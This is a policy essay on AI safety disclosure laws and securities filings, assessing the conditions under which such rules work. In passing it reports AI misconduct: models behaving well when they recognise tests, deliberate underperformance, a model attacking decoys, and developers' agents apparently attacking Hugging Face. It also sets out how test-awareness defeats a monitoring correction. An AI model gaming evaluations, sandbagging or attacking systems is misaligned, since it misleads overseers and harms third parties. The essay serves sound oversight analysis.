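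Six conditions help explain why some disclosure rules worked better than others. The evidence for them is indirect, because the rules differed in many ways and no study changed one condition at a time. Chile's warnings also worked without one of the conditions, expert readers, because shoppers could understand them at a glance. A missing condition is therefore a reason to doubt that a rule will work, but not proof that it will fail.

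### A skilled reader with a stake

Professional investors read company accounts because they can profit from them, and their trades protect shareholders who don't read the accounts. Software licences had no such readers. Like company accounts, AI safety reports depend on expert readers, because few customers will read 40,000 words about GPT-6 Astra and fewer still could judge its biology tests.

Supporters of the new laws reply that agencies, researchers and journalists were always the intended readers. The "trust but verify" approach in Singer and colleagues' Carnegie Endowment report relies on government bodies to check companies' disclosures. The record largely supports this reply. The Midas Project compared a model's release with OpenAI's framework and alleged a breach, and trade journalists read beyond OpenAI's summary of the Astra card.

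These readers have less at stake than investors, though, because a journalist who misses an edited commitment usually loses nothing, whereas a fund that misses a lawsuit in a company's accounts loses money. Even professional investors have overlooked changes in annual reports that preceded bad news. Officials have a duty to read the reports, but that achieves little unless their agency employs people who can question the tests.

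Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from a free-market think tank, welcomes SB 53 but raises the same concern. It warns that the quarterly summaries of internal risk, due even when nothing has changed, may become a formality unless the Office of Emergency Services analyses them. A few specialists could study the summaries closely, since there would be only 20 a year. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, an essay critical of the law, names five companies that the law would cover in practice, and each would file four times a year.

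Insurers would normally read safety reports carefully too, because they pay for accidents, but they may not cover the largest AI risks. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. So the condition that reports have careful readers only partly holds. New York's plan to fund an oversight office from developers' fees could strengthen it, provided the office hires people with the right skills.

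### Something the reader can do

One condition for success is that readers can act on what a report discloses, and AI safety reports meet it only partly. Gujarat's pollution regulator could order a plant's electricity cut off, and American bank regulators used lending data when deciding on mergers. Heart patients, however, often had little time to find a better surgeon. Readers of AI safety reports have some power, but less than Gujarat's regulator had. California can seek a fine, but SB 53 does not let the state stop a model's release because its safety report reveals a danger.

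The federal government has restricted access to AI models without a safety law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026). The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite legal scholars who consider such interventions less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary regulation.

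This kind of power also gives companies a reason to write less, or to avoid tests that might produce bad news, if they cannot predict which findings will lead to a suspension. A published threshold for suspension and a procedure for contesting the decision would weaken that incentive.

California may soon go further. Its governor has proposed letting the state shut down a model in an emergency and placing every major developer under ongoing oversight by independent evaluators. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a podcast episode in favour of the plan, these were still recommendations on 4 December, though the incoming governor has promised to pursue them. For now the condition partly holds, and it would hold more fully if a regulator could delay or restrict a model on grounds set out in law in advance.

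### A measure that is comparable across firms and over time

The APR lets a borrower compare a payday loan with a credit card, and Chile's limits apply to the same weight of every cereal. There is no such common measure of how dangerous an AI model is. California lets each developer choose its tests and thresholds. Even a single tester's results can vary widely. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270.

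Readers can compare models from the same company more easily than models from different companies. OpenAI ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks, so readers can see that serious misconduct flags fell by more than half. But OpenAI can drop or change the test next time, and nobody can compare the result with a figure from Anthropic.

OpenAI has proposed comparable transparency reports as part of a federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that this requirement, like the proposed outside audits, depends on earlier steps that the proposal leaves unstated, namely deciding what to measure and how. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and foreign rules up to June 2026, found broad consensus on aims but disagreement over key definitions and scope.

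The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI startups, has proposed a short standard label. In *AI Model Facts*, Perault says the label could list a model's release date, the date its training data ends, the languages it supports, the company's location, links to its terms of service, and scores on well-established benchmarks. Only companies that train a base model would have to publish one, and they would update it if an important fact changed. A startup that adapts someone else's model would be exempt, because it may not know how the original developer trained it.

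Perault leaves out predictions about safety for legal reasons. American courts allow the government to compel commercial disclosures mainly when they are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. A federal appeals court ruled against two California laws, one requiring companies to assess the risks their services posed to children and the other requiring social media companies to report on their moderation policies. The court found that the second law made companies express a view on disputed topics. Perault expects laws that force AI developers to speculate about future harm to fail in the same way.

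That is a serious warning for a law that requires judgements about catastrophe. A summary of tests a company has already run is more factual than such judgements, so courts might treat it differently. Perault's argument about cost is weaker against SB 53, which already requires only basic facts from smaller developers, much like those on his label.

The label would help someone choose a model for translation, and a developer could produce it cheaply, but it would reveal almost nothing about whether the model might help with a weapon or attack other companies' systems. Sugar content is useful to disclose because it is closely related to the harm, unlike a release date, which is only easy to compare. Well-established benchmarks also go out of date, as ExploitBench did when Astra scored 100%.

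This condition does not currently hold. It would partly hold if one government body ran the same tests, with the same settings, on every major model and published the results. The UK's AI Security Institute did something close to this when it compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Claims that an independent body checks, with penalties for false ones

European securities rules worked best under strict regulators, and Gujarat's auditors reported honestly when the plants no longer hired them. These conditions hold only partly for AI developers. Outside organisations tested Astra, but OpenAI wrote the summaries in its report, and OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards were sufficient rests partly on a private document. The EU's AI Office can evaluate a model itself and fine a large company far more than an American state can. California's maximum fine is $1 million, less than a millionth of Anthropic's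 value.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three gaps in laws on training data transparency. There is a specification gap when the facts a law requires don't serve its purpose, an enforcement gap when no one ensures that those facts are accurate, and an impact gap when accurate disclosures change neither what developers do nor what the public understands.

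Training data is especially hard to check from outside. A model can memorise a document without ever reproducing it, so failing to extract the text is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. A tester may be able to confirm that a company used the sources it lists, but finding the sources it left out is much harder because the tester does not know what to look for. Testers also cannot learn from questioning a model whether people agreed to the use of their data or how much the workers who labelled it earned.

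Their pessimism about verification applies less to safety tests. An independent team with the same version of a model and the same safeguards switched off can repeat a hacking exercise, much as a second team in Gujarat sampled the same pipe. The team would need access that ordinary customers do not have, but a law could require developers to grant it. Incidents are harder to verify because officials may not know that one happened. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, to the EU's AI Office. LawAI attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about what the reporting duty covers, so the failure to report is not clear evidence of concealment.

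The FRONTIER Act is one of several proposals that would strengthen outside checking. It would require annual independent audits of large developers. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed verifier, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse. The verifier would judge whether the company had followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, while Illinois's audits will not judge the framework itself.

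The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* makes the same distinction and compares independent verification to a crash test. It supports a proposal for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to work with other agencies and outside experts to decide how much risk is acceptable. It objects that developers are currently "grading their own homework".

Licensing verifiers does not remove their reason to please the companies that hire them, and Gujarat's auditors had this incentive even though they were certified. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a plan closer to the reform that worked there. The government would accredit and supervise private verifiers, examine developers itself, and eventually assign one verifier to each area of risk. The evidence from Gujarat suggests also paying verifiers centrally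 and adding surprise repeat tests, which may be difficult if few organisations have the skills.

This condition partly holds. The EU has the strongest official powers, and the most useful checks come from testers whom no American state law requires. Assigned testers paid from a common fund would do more to meet this condition than a larger fine, because a fine deters only false claims that somebody is likely to discover.

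### A measure that is hard to game

Mine owners could not easily hide serious injuries, and fracking companies could not change a river's salt readings by reporting differently. But restaurant scores in Los Angeles bunched at the lowest score that earned an A, and surgeons could improve their death rates by turning away very sick patients. AI developers can similarly affect their test results by choosing which tasks to include and how to count refusals or cheating.

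Safety reports are also harder to rely on than the other measures because a model may behave better when it recognises a test, even if its developer never intended this, whereas a cereal's sugar content does not change when a laboratory measures it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, recognises 60% of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. In 1,000 tests, it will misbehave in 5% of the 400 it does not recognise, so the tester will record 20 cases, or 2%.

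The tester might try to correct for this by dropping every run in which the model's written reasoning mentions a test. If the model mentions a test in only 100 runs, the remaining 900 runs contain 20 cases, or 2.2%, so the tester still misses more than half of the problem. OpenAI's similar check on Astra has the same limit.

This condition fails for alignment tests, which try to measure how a model will behave. It comes closer to holding for tests of ability, because a model that breaks into a hardened system has shown that it can, though a low score may still reflect refusals or deliberate underperformance. Real use would provide better evidence on behaviour. A developer could report the number of confirmed incidents per million tasks, under a common definition, and let outsiders inspect a random sample of the records. Companies could still lower that number by looking less hard for incidents,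 so the sample would matter as much as the count.

### A discloser that expects to be judged and can change the product

Chilean yogurt makers could replace sugar cheaply and nearly all did, while most cookie makers could not. AI developers are more like the yogurt makers, because they can retrain a model, restrict who may use it or postpone its release. They also know that journalists, rivals and prosecutors will examine what they publish. The prospect of scrutiny may be enough to prompt action, since American manufacturers promised to cut toxic releases before the public saw the first figures.

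Developers have also shown that they can respond. Astra never attacked the decoys that GPT-5.6 Sol attacked in more than half of runs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote at the end of November that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, 2026). This condition holds, but disclosure laws may not have caused these responses, because the Hugging Face attack gave developers a strong reason to act whatever the law made them publish.

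Developers can also respond by changing the promise, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. Delay may also become more expensive. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic had committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of which it could not cancel. It would therefore owe roughly $414 billion even if it paused. The condition would weaken if these payments made a long delay unaffordable.

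### Rare disasters and short-lived models

The mine study could detect an effect because miners are injured every year. Catastrophic AI accidents are too rare to serve as outcome data. Suppose the chance of one is 1% a year and a disclosure law halves it to 0.5%. Over 20 years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, without the law and 0.995²⁰, or 90%, with it. Two decades without a catastrophe would be likely either way, so nobody could tell from them whether the law had worked.

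Aviation faced a similar difficulty and found other things to learn from. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assuring Intelligence* describes how, in the United States, an independent board investigates crashes and publishes its analyses, and a protected system lets people report near misses voluntarily. AI has near misses too, but current laws cover few of them. For example, SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

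Counts of near misses are hard to interpret. If companies report 30 in one year and 90 in the next, their models may have become more dangerous, or their staff may have become better at noticing problems and more willing to admit them. A regulator that punished every increase would lead companies to report less. The details of each case are more useful than the count because they can reveal a shared cause before it leads to a disaster, though the worst failure may still come from a cause that no near miss has exposed.

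Another difference is that AI models change quickly, whereas sugar is the same substance it was when food companies began using nutrition labels in 1994. Anthropic published safety reports on three models in about two months in 2026. In its prospectus, the company acknowledged that new models may arrive too fast for it to evaluate them fully, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Developers may replace every model a test was designed for before researchers agree on the test.

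The legal definitions can also go out of date. Reason Foundation notes that algorithms have often become twice as efficient every 16 months. At that rate, three doublings in four years would let a developer match one of today's 10^26-operation models with an eighth of the computing, or 1.25 × 10^25 operations. California's law would not cover the new model, but the EU's threshold of 10^25 still would.

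Keeping reports comparable can conflict with keeping them current, because a fixed test allows comparison only until it becomes too easy, and a flexible rule lets every company report something different. Regulators could ease this conflict by standardising how companies report their tests before standardising the tests themselves. For example, every report could state how the developer counted refusals and cheating, which safeguards were off, how long outside testers had with the model, and how often the model appeared to recognise a test. This information would remain useful after a particular benchmark had gone out of date.

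### Whether transparency laws are enough

The strongest argument for narrow laws is that AI changes quickly. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. ExploitBench is an example of the problem, since a law that had written that test into a safety standard would already need replacing. Reason Foundation adds that disclosure lets lawmakers respond to demonstrated risks and leaves companies free to experiment.

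Both present transparency as a way to hold companies to their commitments or to inform later rules, and the record on each purpose is mixed. OpenAI interpreted its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and no authority has publicly settled whether its interpretation was right. In 2026 the public learned much about the risks of internal testing, but mostly because agents attacked a company and the company disclosed it. Reason Foundation reasonably proposes judging SB 53 by whether its reports reveal meaningful patterns in how models behave and help the state respond. It also warns that routine filings could push legislators towards heavier rules.

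In a *Wall Street Journal* opinion article in March 2026, the economist Roland Fryer argued that uniform rules such as New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act produce paperwork without revealing which companies are dangerous. His criticism fits some documents, including vague statements about data that could describe any model, but not all the reports. OpenAI, for example, told outsiders how often GPT-5.6 Sol attacked decoys under pressure.

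Fryer would let companies choose between two kinds of regulation. Under the first, a company gives a certified auditor full access in return for lighter rules. Under the second, it keeps its secrets but must pay for any harm it causes, even if it was not careless. Safe companies should prefer the auditor and dangerous ones should prefer secrecy, so the regulator can infer something about a company's safety from its choice.

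Suppose companies can choose between strict liability and an audit. The expected harm is $50 million a year from a safe company and $500 million from a dangerous one, and each would expect to pay that amount under strict liability. An audit costs $20 million and has an 80% chance of catching a dangerous company, which would then pay a $1 billion penalty. The safe company saves $30 million by choosing the audit. The dangerous company chooses liability because it would expect to pay $20 million + 0.8 × $1 billion = $820 million under the audit.

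The scheme depends on a good auditor. If audits catch a dangerous company only 40% of the time, its expected cost under the audit falls to $420 million, so it chooses that option and receives the lighter rules meant for safe companies. Gujarat's old system shows how easily audits can become that weak.

Liability also works poorly for the largest harms. A company worth $1.5 trillion could pay at most 15% of a $10 trillion disaster, so it would have too little reason to prevent one. Fryer's choice also requires a company to know how dangerous it is before it chooses. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the probable attackers of Hugging Face until four days after the victim disclosed the attack. The choice may suit smaller and more familiar harms better than the catastrophes that the new state laws address.

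The Stanford essay instead concludes that SB 53 is a start but needs performance standards and stronger enforcement. It objects that the law requires companies to describe their safety work but not to prove that it prevents harm. An earlier bill, which was vetoed, would have banned deploying models that failed defined safety tests. The essay also criticises the small fines and the reliance on one state office that has many other cases to pursue.

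Some of its evidence is weak. The essay points out that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and that nutrition labels have not solved obesity, but a rule can be worth having without solving the whole problem. Disclosure can also work without a performance standard. Chile's producers cut sugar even though the labelling law set no maximum. However, they would have lost customers by doing nothing.

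The essay's conclusion is more persuasive where the victims are outsiders. A town poisoned by a factory cannot take its business elsewhere, and neither could the victims of an AI-assisted attack. In Gujarat, accurate pollution readings helped because the regulator punished plants that far exceeded a legal limit. This suggests that disclosure about catastrophic risk needs a limit that officials can enforce, even if they begin with a few clear prohibitions and leave the rest to company frameworks.

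### Using securities law

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) would rely on investors, who already have money at stake. It proposes that the SEC explain which AI risks are material and add an AI incident heading to Form 8-K, modelled on its cyber rule. Companies would also describe in each annual report how they manage AI and who oversees it. They would file an 8-K for serious effects, such as a model mispricing loans or a service outage, but not for a model change alone.

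To show that investors lack information, one study collected 7,856 reports on AI that 1,741 companies filed on Form 8-K between November 2022 and September 2025. An AI model classified the tone of the 7,440 reports with enough text as 66.6% positive, 18.4% negative and 15.1% neutral. The reports rarely mentioned safety. Investors mostly heard good news, but this doesn't show that companies hid bad news. Many of the filings announced contracts or financial results, and many companies may have had no AI incident to report.

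When Strauss and colleagues wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies, which left an obvious gap in the plan. They blame a 2012 law that made it easier to stay private. Companies previously had to register with the SEC once they had 500 shareholders of record. The law raised the limit to 2,000, or 500 who do not meet an income or wealth test. A fund that pools money from hundreds of people can count as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues want to reverse these changes.

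Anthropic has since listed its shares, at a value of about $1.5 trillion according to Hot Air, which makes it a current test case. Its prospectus had 335 pages, 93 of them on risks. The economist Bhaskar Chakravorti counted 69,800 words on risks to investors, which would take nearly four hours to read. He objected that the company wrote little about risks to everyone else, and called for a second prospectus on those risks (Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*).

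Expert readers did read Anthropic's S-1 filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz called such filings mostly repetitive boilerplate but found parts that deserved attention, including the description of the company's central risk. He thought it mentioned the danger to human survival only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. This is one reader's opinion, but Mowshowitz has also reviewed many safety reports, so he could compare what Anthropic told investors with what it had told the public.

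A materiality test also fits catastrophic risk poorly. Paying for $1 billion in property damage, California's threshold for a catastrophe, would cost Anthropic less than 0.1% of its value. Such damage might still be material because of its effect on customers or future regulation, but the test could miss harm that the company would never pay for. Investors could sell their shares but would have little say over the response, because the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

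Common Dreams argues that a company should not warn of catastrophe and then sell shares before a public authority can evaluate the danger or stop deployment. That is a fair criticism of securities disclosure as a replacement for safety regulation. As an addition to regulation, securities disclosure has one clear advantage over SB 53, because investors can sue over false statements. In 2024 they brought 14 class actions over allegedly misleading claims about AI, up from seven in 2023, according to Strauss and colleagues. A listed developer therefore has a stronger financial reason to keep its public safety claims consistent with its internal records.
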